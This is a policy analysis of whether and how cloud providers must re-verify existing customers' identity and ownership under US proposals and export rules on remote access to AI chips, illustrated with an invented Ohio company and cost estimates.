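# Re-verifying existing cloud customers: old accounts, periodic refresh and changes in control

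## Why does a verified cloud customer need checking again?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. In its most basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google rents out processing, storage or networking, and the customer decides what software to run on it. The rented machines now often contain accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that do the calculations for training and running AI models. Governments increasingly want providers to establish who their customers are and keep that information current, a duty that banks call know your customer (KYC). A provider can do most of this work when a customer signs up, but the customer may stay for years, and the provider's records go out of date as the customer's staff, owners and plans change. Re-verification concerns whether, when and how the provider should check a customer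 again.

### Opening an account

Signing up for a cloud account requires little information. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks a new customer for an email address, a password, contact details, a payment method and a phone number, and sends a code to the phone. Some customers in India go through an extra check. The account usually works within minutes, though activation can take a day. According to AWS's setup guide, the customer chooses between a "personal" and a "business" account, which differ only in the billing information required. None of the listed steps requires a business to disclose who owns it.

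Other providers seem to have worked in much the same way. Respondents to a 2021 US Commerce Department request for comments said that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also runs US export controls, described these responses in its proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A customer who wants hundreds of accelerators will usually also have to request a higher usage limit or negotiate a contract. The provider may learn more about the customer through that process, but basic sign-up doesn't guarantee it.

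Identification means collecting what a customer says about itself, such as its name, address and owners. Verification means checking those statements against documents or independent data, such as a passport or a company register. AWS puts its phone code under the heading "Identity verification", but the code shows only that the person signing up has the phone. The 2024 proposal separated the two activities more clearly. Providers would have collected basic information from every customer but verified only the foreign ones, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who each one was.

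Monitoring comes later and covers how the customer uses its account: which internet addresses it logs in from, how many chips it runs and for how long, and which card it pays with. A provider can monitor an account closely and still miss a sale of the customer's shares, because the sale does not appear in server logs.

### Why governments want the names

The first concern was cyberattacks. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) describes foreign hackers who rent American servers for attacks, then move to replacement servers and destroy the evidence before US officials can obtain information through legal process. Resellers make the hackers harder to trace because they rent capacity from a provider and rent it out to their own customers, so the provider's file may contain only the reseller's name.

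Re-checking old accounts will rarely catch hackers who discard an account after each job, because they will usually be gone before a second check falls due. Some of the people who wrote to the Commerce Department in 2021 doubted that even the first check would work, because they thought malicious actors were savvy enough to get around it. A better argument for re-checking, based more on reasoning than on data, is that once sign-up becomes strict, an old account with a clean file becomes worth buying or stealing.

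AI training raises a different problem because the customer stays with the provider. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security worried that foreign actors could rent large computing clusters to train models that assist or automate cyberattacks. Training a large model can take weeks or months on the same machines, and a company that does it once will probably want to do it again. A provider therefore has both time and reason to notice changes in the customer.

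Export controls supply the third motive, and by late 2026 perhaps the most pressing. These rules traditionally attach to goods that cross a border. A company that rents a chip in another country gets the use of it without importing anything. When the bureau announced a new rule in November 2026, it gave this as the reason: restricted customers could reach advanced American chips remotely, including through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

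### Who stands behind the customer

An existing account here means one that a customer opened before a given identification rule took effect, whether or not anyone ever verified the customer. Some existing accounts have extensive records, and others have only an email address and a card number.

When the customer is a company, the terms "beneficial owner" and "ultimate parent" also matter, and they are easy to confuse. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns a set share of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The 2024 proposal set the share at 25% and counted only individuals as beneficial owners. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

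A provider that knows a customer's beneficial owners can't assume it also knows the customer's ultimate parent, or vice versa. Suppose a large listed firm in Shanghai owns all of a small firm in Kuala Lumpur, and no shareholder of the Shanghai firm has more than 3%. No individual meets the 25% test for beneficial ownership of the Malaysian firm, although someone may still qualify through substantial control. Its ultimate parent is clearly Chinese. A foreign individual who buys an American start-up outright becomes its beneficial owner but doesn't give it a parent company.

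On May 31, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that its license requirement for advanced chips depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement dates from November 2023 and covers subsidiaries, wherever they operate, of companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The guidance arose from the question of whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get top Nvidia processors without the required licenses, as Quartz (2026) reported. A customer file that gives a Malaysian address for such a subsidiary is accurate but omits the location of its parent's headquarters, which determines whether the requirement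 applies.

### Four ways for a good record to go bad

Harrow Creek Imaging, an invented company, develops software that reads medical scans. It rents 200 H100 chips, or 25 servers with eight chips each. It is an Ohio corporation with 1,000,000 shares. Its two founders hold 400,000 each, and employees and early backers hold the rest in small lots. In 2023 its cloud provider checked the state registration and the founders' identity documents and recorded both founders as beneficial owners. The provider found no problems, and everything in the file was accurate at the time.

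**Account details change.** The office manager who opened the account leaves, the company moves, or the card expires. AWS advises businesses to register an email alias that the company can manage, because the person who sets up the account may later change roles or companies. Most such changes are innocent, but they can still cause problems. AWS support staff use the details on file to confirm the identity of a customer who has lost access, so a former employee whose own address is still the main one on the account might find it easier to claim than the company would. Outdated contact details also make later checks harder. If a provider requests new documents through an inbox nobody reads, it will get no reply and won't know whether the customer is a shell company or the manager has left.

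**Control passes to someone else.** One founder sells her 400,000 shares to an investor abroad, who now owns 40% of Harrow Creek. The company's name, address, registration number, email, card and chips all stay the same. Only the list of owners in the provider's file is now wrong, and nothing alerts the provider. Control could also pass without a share sale if the founders gave their login to another firm. The list of owners would still be right, but the wrong people would be running the servers. Logins from a new country might expose the borrowed account, but checking login locations would probably not reveal the share sale, because the same engineers in Ohio would keep logging in.

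**The use changes.** Harrow Creek needs only 80 of its chips at night, so it starts renting the other 120 to outside firms and becomes a reseller. Its identity record is still correct but no longer shows the provider who is using the machines. Legal definitions can miss this kind of change. In 2021, White House drafters defined a reseller account as one "established" to supply customers who would offer the service to third parties, which fits awkwardly with an account opened for medical scans. The company might instead stop reading scans and train a large general-purpose model. Then only the purpose would be new, and the people in control would still be the ones the provider verified.

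**New rules can require information the provider never collected.** In this case Harrow Creek has done nothing, and its file is as accurate as it was in 2023, but the file is now incomplete. In January 2026 the US eased its review of certain chip exports to China and Macau but attached conditions. Applicants must describe the recipient's KYC procedures for preventing unauthorized remote access and list the intended remote cloud users in countries that include Belarus, China and Cuba, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The November 2026 rule made licensing depend on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains. Harrow Creek has no parent and could confirm this in one email, but a provider with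 thousands of business customers has more to do if its sign-up forms never asked about parent companies.

The last cause, a new legal question, reaches every account on the same published date, so lawmakers can decide in advance what to do about existing accounts. One option is grandfathering, which exempts them for a time or for good. The other causes, changes in details, control and use, affect one customer at a time, on dates that the provider usually doesn't know. A provider has two basic tools for these changes. It can re-check customers on a fixed schedule, as banks have long done (a periodic refresh), or it can name certain changes that require a review whenever somebody learns of them (event triggers).

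### How existing accounts entered US cloud policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose, within 180 days, regulations requiring US providers to verify foreign customers. The minimum standards were to cover "the opening of an Account or the maintenance of an existing Account", so from the start a provider's duty might have continued after sign-up.

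The phrase could mean accounts already open when a rule takes effect, or every account for as long as it stays open. The order sets no interval for repeat checks and doesn't define "maintenance". Other passages favor the broader reading. The order defines an account as a "formal business relationship", which continues over time, and calls for providers to record the internet address, date and time of each access for "ongoing verification" that the foreign customer still owns the account. It also lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit certain foreign persons from "opening or maintaining" accounts, or set conditions on them, so a customer who passed the first check could still lose service. However, the order also directs the department to avoid undue burdens on providers and allows exemptions for specific types of account. That exemption power could arguably support a lenient rule for old accounts.

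The order's definitions also leave a gap for US companies with foreign owners. The order concerns foreign persons, and it counts any entity organized under US law as a US person. If a foreign buyer took all 1,000,000 shares of Harrow Creek, the company would still be an Ohio corporation and therefore domestic. To address this, the 2024 proposal would have required a provider to verify a US customer's account once a foreign beneficial owner joined it.

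The order gave instructions to the Commerce Department, and providers would have no obligations under it until the department issued a regulation. The department's proposal appeared three years later, so O'Brien (2021) was premature in announcing, in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, that the order "closes" a longstanding security loophole.

By then a second order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, had asked for further regulations (White House, 2023). US providers would have to report foreign persons who used their services to train large AI models with potential for cyberattacks, and make sure that their foreign resellers verified foreign customers. The reseller provision covered anyone who "opens an account or maintains an existing account", which includes existing customers more plainly than the 2021 text does.

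The reporting duty had a provisional threshold with two parts. Training the model had to take more than 10^26 operations, and it had to happen on a cluster in a single data center with fast networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a cluster would need around 100,000 of them to meet the threshold. Harrow Creek's 200 chips have a capacity of about 2 × 10^17 operations per second, one five-hundredth of the cluster figure, and would need some 16 years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The report would have covered only the very largest foreign training runs, and a customer could multiply its use many times without coming near the threshold.

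President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, and in a further order that month the White House told officials to review every action taken under it. The 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, survived. It rests on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president extended for another year on March 24, 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) still lists the order, with its reference to existing accounts, among the measures taken under that emergency.

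## What do the rules for cloud providers say about existing customers?

As of December 2026, no US regulation seems to require cloud providers in general to identify their customers. A January 2024 proposal would have done so, but the Commerce Department appears never to have finished it. The rule that does bind some providers is an export control on chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026. It matters for existing customers because a data center operator must know who its customers are and who owns them to tell whether it needs a license.

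### Old accounts in the 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would have required each US IaaS provider to keep a written Customer Identification Program, a set of procedures for collecting, checking and storing customer information. For each foreign customer, the provider would have needed a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address, a phone number, and the IP addresses used to access the account, with the date and time of each access. A company would also have had to name its beneficial owners. The bureau left out national identification numbers because public comments persuaded it that checking them would be unduly burdensome.

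It is unclear whether these rules applied to accounts that were already open. In the preamble, the explanation that precedes the regulation, the bureau wrote that providers would collect information from "existing and prospective customers, that is, those who have applied for an account". Every existing customer applied at some point, so the phrase may include all of them. It may also mean only current applicants, but then the word "existing" would be redundant.

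The provisions on collecting data are written mainly for new accounts. A provider would have had to obtain the minimum information from any "potential" foreign customer, and verify it, "prior to opening an Account". In 2025, a provider could not have done that for a company that had signed up in 2019.

Other provisions make sense only if the proposal covers old accounts. Its definition of "customer" includes anyone who contracts with a provider to "create or maintain" an account, and a provider's program would have needed procedures for verifying "each foreign customer". Providers would also have reported to the department how many accounts belonged to foreign customers they had not verified, when each account was opened, and what they planned to do about the missing verification and by when. A provider that had never verified anyone would have had to include all its foreign accounts in its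 first report. None of the identification provisions exempts accounts by opening date. On balance, the proposal probably reached old foreign accounts, though more through the reporting form than through the identification duty, and a final rule would have needed to say explicitly whether it did.

The bureau expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule. It also planned to give providers up to a year to bring their foreign resellers into compliance. It did not propose extra time for old accounts, so a provider with fifteen years of customers would have had the same deadline as a new one.

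The bureau's paperwork estimate suggests that it had not thought much about that backlog. It expected the proposal to affect between 25 and 1,837 companies (the upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country). It estimated that setting up a program would take each provider 274 hours on average, which is about 20 seconds per account for a provider with 50,000 old accounts. Updating and certifying the program would take another 91 hours a year.

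### American customers who stop being American-owned

Providers would not have had to verify accounts belonging to US persons. According to the preamble, two events would have ended this exemption for a customer, gaining a new foreign beneficial owner or reselling some of its capacity to a foreign person. The sale of 40% of Harrow Creek to an investor abroad would therefore have required the provider to verify the account.

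But the exceptions don't appear in the regulation itself. Under the regulation, once a provider has established that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the account "will not be subject to any other regulation in this subpart". That subpart includes the provision under which customers would report new owners. Harrow Creek was entirely American-owned when its provider checked it in 2023, so the regulation, read literally, would not have required it to report the sale or its provider to ask about one. The bureau's intention is clear enough from the preamble, and a court might well have given it weight, but a compliance officer working from the regulation could reasonably have concluded that no further checks were needed.

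The exemption for US customers was also narrower than it looks. A provider would have had to use "reasonable due diligence" to find out the true identity of anyone claiming to be a US person. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, that might have meant extending most or all of the program to every account holder. This would have mattered especially for old accounts, because a provider whose sign-up form had never asked about nationality or ownership would have had to go through its whole customer list to learn which customers the rule covered.

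### Refresh without a schedule

In the proposed identification rules, the only duties to keep a customer's record current are in a paragraph headed "Periodic review". The Bureau of Industry and Security would have required each program to include "risk-based procedures" for making customers report any beneficial owners they add and for "periodic continued verification" of the information they have given. The paragraph sets no interval, so a provider could have chosen one year for a customer with thousands of accelerators and ten years for a customer with a small website, and defended both as risk-based.

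The ownership trigger has gaps too. It depends on the customer to come forward, and the paragraph covers only owners who join. If one of three owners leaves and this gives the other two control, the trigger doesn't apply because the customer has added nobody. The form that providers would have filed with the department was broader and covered how they learn of "adding or removing" owners, but it is odd to put a duty in a reporting form and leave it out of the rule.

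The provisions on foreign resellers are inconsistent. One would have required a reseller's program to include periodic review, but two others listed the requirements for resellers and left it out. A reseller in Singapore, for example, could have argued that it had to verify its customers only once.

The proposal did include one fixed interval. Every year, each provider would have certified to the department that it had reviewed its program, updated it for new services and threats, and recorded the outcome of each failed verification. The filing would also have updated the count of unverified foreign accounts. But because the certification covered the provider's procedures, a provider could have truthfully certified without contacting any verified customers that year, as long as its procedures didn't require it.

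The bureau also asked for comments on whether a provider should collect identifying information again when a foreign person logs in to an account that nobody has used for more than two years. Providers would have had to keep identity records for only two years after the account was last accessed or closed, so a provider might already have deleted the records of a customer who came back in the third year. A dormant account that becomes active again is also the kind that someone might have bought or stolen, and the provider can detect the login without the customer's help.

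The Commerce Secretary could have exempted a provider from the entire identification program, including the periodic review, if it ran an approved program for deterring abuse, built around warning signs such as suspicious account activity. That exemption is sensible if the concern is hacking, which shows up in how an account behaves, but it is poorly suited to checking ownership, which account activity doesn't reveal.

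The proposal seems to have gone no further. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a March 2025 copy of the document. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the presidential instruction behind the parts on foreign resellers' programs and on reports of large AI training runs. The provisions on identifying foreign customers and their owners are based on the 2021 order, which is still in effect, so the Commerce Department could take them up again.

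### The November 2026 rule works through the chips

The export control requires a company to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center if the company has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The requirement is in section 744.24 of the export regulations, and officials will decide applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Indirect access also counts, so the requirement can still apply when a Chinese-owned firm rents the computing power through a reseller in Singapore.

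Suppose an operator in Malaysia orders 2,000 Nvidia chips. The seller has to consider who will use them. If the operator's main customer is the Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of a Shanghai company, the seller needs a license before it ships. The Malaysian operator therefore has to know its customers' parents well enough to answer the seller's questions, and a false or lazy answer may cost it the chips. (Malaysia is also one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to which advanced chips now need a license in any case, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company or has a US-headquartered ultimate parent.)

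The new control appears not to cover data centers inside the United States, since chips that stay in the country are never exported. The unfinished 2024 proposal had almost the reverse coverage, because it would have applied to US providers but not to their foreign subsidiaries. For example, the proposal would have applied to a Chinese-owned company renting chips in Virginia, while the rule now in force applies if that company rents them from an American provider's subsidiary in Malaysia.

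"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules, or roughly 760 H100 chips. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual ratings. An operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings if the buildings are "linked". Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, which seems to fit an ordinary cloud region. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the machines serving Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

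It is less clear whether to add together the use of unrelated customers. Suppose three unrelated Chinese-owned companies each rent 5,000,000 TPP in the same data center. Each is well below the threshold, but together they exceed it. The bureau's explanation refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". Morrison Foerster lists how the threshold aggregates use among the key issues for public comment, which is open until January 19, 2027. If the total includes all such customers, an operator can't limit its ownership checks to its largest accounts, because a customer with a hundred chips could push the data center over the threshold.

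### When a customer changes after the chips arrive

The license duty continues after the chips are delivered. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that if a data center later starts to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer will need a license then. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

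This is the closest thing in current US law to an event trigger for cloud customers. It most clearly covers a new Chinese customer or an existing one that rents more, but the wording seems to reach acquisitions as well. Suppose a company in Shenzhen buys a Malaysian software company that rents 1,000 H100s from a local data center. The machines, engineers and invoices stay the same, but from the day the sale closes the data center is serving a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. On a natural reading, the operator needs a license from that day, even if it doesn't learn of the sale until a month later.

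A change of purpose can matter too, even if the customer's owners stay the same. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer could rent a large cluster under that exemption and later use some of it to train a general-purpose model, to which the exemption would no longer apply. An operator relying on the exemption therefore needs some way of knowing what the customer is running, both when the contract is signed and afterwards.

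In its summary, the bureau requires data centers to use "robust due diligence" to find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country has a stake in a customer or control over it, directly or through other companies. This inquiry is broader than the license test, which depends on headquarters and parent companies, because it would also identify minority shareholders. The summary doesn't specify which documents to check or how often to repeat the inquiry.

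The definition of "knowledge" puts pressure on operators to repeat the check. Under export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's willful avoidance of facts, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted when it borrowed the definition for its 2024 proposal. An operator that checked a customer's parent once in 2024 and has since ignored press reports of a takeover is in a weak position. An operator that checks every year but misses a private share sale between checks is in a much better position, though the rule doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Operators will probably choose an interval they would be comfortable defending, which may lead to careful checks at large companies and very little checking at small ones.

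### Ninety days for services already running

The bureau gave existing services a short grace period but no permanent exemption. A data center that was providing significant computing power to covered companies before November 19, 2026 must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, if it wants to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The grace period covers only services that were running before publication, so it would not apply to the Malaysian company that a Shenzhen buyer acquires next spring.

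The operator has to obtain the license within three months, and on the bureau's wording, applying for it isn't enough. In that time it must find out which customers have a relevant parent, add up what they use across linked sites, prepare an application and wait for officials to decide. The first step could take an afternoon if the operator already held the parent's name for each large customer, but it may take much of the three months if the operator recorded only the local company.

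The deadline also carries an unusual threat of "future export restrictions," which suggests that the government would cut off an operator's supply of new chips. That would hurt a growing business far more than one that has finished building. The phrase doesn't clearly make continuing the old service after February 17 a violation in itself. The bureau may have chosen it because its power over chips exported years ago, under the rules of the time, is debatable.

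Lawyers dispute what the November document asserts about the legal status of earlier data center deployments with remote access for Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster call those assertions "significant but contestable". The case against the bureau starts with its own advisory opinion of January 2009, which said that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. The bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley conclude that before November, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places where shipping the chips would have required a license. They think the new rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

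The bureau presents the change as "a logical extension of existing controls". That is partly justified, because the rules already required a license to export such chips for a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. But renting time on a chip that somebody else owns is a different transaction, and the bureau had told the industry so twice. Wiley therefore seem to be right that ordinary cloud rentals were lawful before November 2026. Particular deployments could still have broken other rules, for example if the supposed data center operator was a front for the customer.

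The dispute could discourage operators from re-checking old customers. An operator that does so now will create a record of how much computing power each Chinese-owned company used, and since when. It needs that record for its license application, but if the bureau holds to a broad view of past violations, the record could also become evidence against the operator. A clear statement that past rentals carry no penalty would make honest reviews more likely.

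Early reports suggest that the rule has disrupted business. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to a news summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also reported that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had paused related loans. The total covers roughly the first two weeks and combines lost contracts with ones that may resume. Some of the disruption must come from the new country-based license requirement, which would have stopped shipments even if every operator had perfect customer records. The total is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of re-checking customers.

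### Other texts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on selling chips to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, applies to the H200 and chips of similar or lower power. Applicants must list intended cloud users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, as well as companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. The recipient's KYC procedures must keep out military and other prohibited users.

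The list describes the customers the recipient expects when the exporter applies, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it. However, a recipient that rents out the chips needs the bureau's authorization to pass model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a user not listed on the license. So the recipient may have to go back to the government when a new customer wants a copy of a trained model, but possibly not when the customer only wants to rent the chips. The bureau expected the policy to add about 100 license applications a year, so few providers will ever deal with these conditions.

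The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control remote access to sensitive technology directly, as it controls exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Under the bill, the department would no longer have to tie every customer rule to the movement of a chip, though the bill itself would not require providers to check anyone.

California came close to imposing a more specific duty in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed that September. When a customer used enough computing power to train a very large AI model, the operator of the cluster would have had to collect the customer's identity and business purpose. The operator would then have had to validate that information again before each later use of that size. Because the checks depended on use instead of a fixed schedule, an existing customer would have been checked at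 its next large training run, however old its account, and customers without such runs would not have been checked at all. The rule would have been difficult to apply to a customer that rents a large cluster continuously, because it's hard to tell where one use ends and the next begins.

Outside the US, India has gone furthest toward a general requirement that cloud providers identify their customers. In April 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions that require data centers and cloud companies to register customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, their reasons for hiring the service, and their "ownership pattern". Providers must keep this information for at least five years after a customer leaves. The directions require the information to be accurate, but they don't require providers to check it again at set intervals or after specific events,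 such as a sale of the customer's company.

| Text | Status | Accounts already open | Scheduled refresh | Events that prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed identification rule, January 2024 | Not enacted | Probably covered if foreign; about one year to comply | "Periodic", with no interval; yearly certification of the provider's program | Customer adds a beneficial owner; for US customers, a foreign owner joins or capacity goes to a foreign person (preamble only) |
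| US export rule on remote access, November 2026 | In force since November 19, 2026 | Large services for covered companies need a license by February 17, 2027 | No interval in the bureau's summary | Data center starts to serve covered companies above 12,000,000 TPP, apparently including after an acquisition |
| US rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | In effect since January 15, 2026 | No separate treatment; exporter lists intended remote users when it applies | None | Recipient wants to pass model weights to an undisclosed user |
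| California Senate Bill 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | Covered at the next very large use | None by calendar | Each repeat use large enough to train a covered model |
| India's CERT-In directions, April 2022 | Issued; binding on providers | No separate treatment | None | None named |

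## Should identification duties reach accounts opened before the rule?

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal did not make clear what providers should do about existing accounts. Whoever writes the next rule will have four main options. To compare them, suppose a new rule takes effect on January 1, 2028, when Harrow Creek Imaging, the fictional Ohio company with 200 H100s, has been a customer for about five years.

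### Four designs

The simplest design covers new accounts only. The provider identifies everyone who signs up from January 1, but does not have to identify Harrow Creek, an existing customer, for as long as it keeps its account. This spares the provider from contacting existing customers, but the rule won't cover the whole customer base until all of them have left.

Under a next-event design, the provider checks an old customer when that customer next does something the rule names, such as signing a new contract, opening another account or asking for more chips. The provider would check Harrow Creek when it asked for a 201st chip. If Harrow Creek stayed at 200 and its contract renewed automatically, the provider might never check it.

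With a single deadline, the provider has to check every old account by a fixed date, say December 31, 2028. The 2024 proposal comes closest to this design, if it covered old accounts at all. The law firm Foley Hoag seems to have thought it did. In a summary on Mondaq (2024), the firm told providers they would have a year to develop a program covering their "current and prospective customers".

The last option is to verify old accounts in order of risk, with an early deadline for the riskiest customers and later ones for the rest. Harrow Creek would probably fall somewhere in the middle. If risk means access to AI computing power, a cloud provider can sort its customers more easily than a bank can, because each customer's invoice lists the number of chips it rents.

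### What an exemption would leave out

Exempting old accounts would leave out many of the customers the government most wants to know about. A company that trains large models has often had its account for years, and moving its data and software elsewhere is expensive. As a hypothetical example, suppose 15% of a provider's ordinary customers leave each year but only 5% of its largest ones do. Five years after the rule takes effect, the provider would still have 44% of the ordinary customers it had at the start and 77% of the largest ones.

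The exemption would also give customers that don't want to name their owners a reason to stay with their current provider. A young cloud company would have to ask nearly all its customers who owns them, while an older rival would have to ask few.

CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include major cloud providers, warned the Commerce Department that identity checks could expand the market for stolen identities and legitimate-looking accounts. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, made the same argument. Both quoted a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advises the president.

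They offered this as a reason to drop the rule, but if they are right about the market, exempting old accounts would make it worse. An account from 2019 would stay exempt, so buyers would know to look for old accounts. The size of the effect is hard to judge because there seems to be little public data on what such accounts sell for. Covering old accounts wouldn't end the trade, since a customer could pass the check and sell its login the next day.

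Exempting every account opened before the effective date also creates a risk of stockpiling, because anyone who reads the proposal has months to open spare accounts. Drafters can mostly prevent this by exempting only accounts that were already open on the day they published the proposal.

### The cost for a provider with a million accounts

The industry's comments focused mainly on cost. The Commerce Department received 21 comments in its first round in 2021. Commenters generally supported verifying all "prospective" customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but most worried that compliance would be expensive. The 2024 comments from trade associations were more hostile. They mostly opposed identification in general, which leaves open how far their arguments apply to old accounts.

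The bureau estimates that all the duties in the proposal would cost the industry between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year, but this leaves out old accounts. Its cost tables in the Federal Register (2024) are based on each provider checking between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. The bureau assumes that each check takes an operations manager about 20 minutes, which costs $39 at $118 an hour including overhead. Checking would therefore cost a provider at most $38,940 a year. Checking 1,000,000 old accounts at $39 each would cost a provider $39 million, about a thousand times that annual maximum.

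The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought $39 was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days to finish it. That range is probably too high for most cloud customers. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and a bank also has to study where a client's money comes from. But 20 minutes is not much time to trace the owners of a foreign company. The coalition pointed out that cloud providers rarely, if ever, ask about beneficial owners today, so they would usually have no ownership information for old business accounts.

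An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the cost of checks depends on which accounts the rule covers. A provider has 1,000,000 existing accounts, of which 10,000 rent accelerators, including 300 that do so at large scale. An automated check of a name, address and payment method against outside data costs $2. A company check, in which a person looks up the registration, owners and parent, costs $200. The provider uses company checks for all accounts that rent accelerators and automated checks for the rest.

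| Old accounts covered | Cost | Cost if a company check costs $500 to $4,500 | What the provider would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | $3.98 million | $6.98 million to $46.98 million | Owners behind the 990,000 ordinary accounts; anyone using a good stolen identity |
| The 10,000 that rent accelerators | $2 million | $5 million to $45 million | Hackers and account thieves who need only ordinary servers |
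| The 300 largest | $60,000 | $150,000 to $1.35 million | The other 9,700 accelerator users, including any customer that splits its chips among several accounts |

Checking the 300 largest customers is cheap even at the banks' highest price. Suppose they rent 1,000 chips each on average and the other 9,700 customers rent 20 each. The 300 then hold about 60% of the rented chips, and checking them costs the provider 20 cents per chip, compared with $10 per chip for the others. The smaller customers still matter, because someone who wanted 760 H100s, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 export rule, could rent them through 38 accounts with 20 chips each.

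Extending the checks from the 10,000 accelerator users to all customers adds another $1.98 million. That is only $2 per additional account, but many ordinary accounts bring in little money. CCIA warned that compliance costs would force providers to withdraw free security services that small businesses and civil society groups rely on. A provider that had to spend $2 on every free account might well close some of them.

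The $2 price also depends on legitimate customers passing the check. If 1% of the 990,000 ordinary customers failed because they had moved house or changed their name, the provider would have 9,900 cases to sort out by hand. At the bureau's $39 each, this would cost about $386,000, and it would annoy customers who had done nothing wrong.

Exempting old accounts would do little to reduce the cost of setting up an identification program, because a provider has to build most of that system for new customers anyway. A member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that setup would take a smaller company at least a year of dedicated engineering and more than $1 million. This estimate is a better argument against the whole rule, or for exempting small providers, than for exempting old accounts.

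Staff time may be a tighter limit than money. In the survey that the coalition cited, most banks handled 2,000 to 4,000 customer reviews a month, and nearly all had at least 500 people working on them. At that pace, full reviews would take 21 to 42 years for a million accounts and two and a half to five months for 10,000. A rule that covers everyone is feasible only if software does nearly all the reviewing.

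Finally, most old accounts are harmless. If hackers controlled 100 of the 990,000 ordinary accounts and the automated check caught them all, the provider would still spend $19,800 per hacker. The check would surely catch far fewer, because a competent hacker would present a stolen identity that passes. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the government had no reliable data on how often foreign hackers abuse cloud accounts or how many of them identity checks would stop. The complaint seems fair, and it is a good reason to hesitate before checking everyone.

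This argument is much weaker for the 300 largest customers. Probably few of them are hackers either, but a law-abiding company can have a parent in Shanghai, and under the export rule the provider needs to know that even if it doesn't suspect the customer of anything.

### Interrupted services, privacy and settled contracts

A failed identity check may delay a new customer by an afternoon, but it can shut down an old customer whose whole business runs on the provider's servers. If Harrow Creek's account stopped working because a request for documents went to the office manager who left in 2026, hospitals would stop getting their scans read. The risk of such a shutdown is a stronger objection than cost, and it applies specifically to old accounts.

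The rule should treat the check and the penalty for missing it separately. It can require a provider to ask customers for identification by a certain date without requiring it to cut off everyone who hasn't answered by then. What a provider should do with customers it can't verify is a large, separate question. Staggering the requests also helps, because a provider can telephone each customer in a batch of 300 but can't handle the replies if it emails a million people on the same day.

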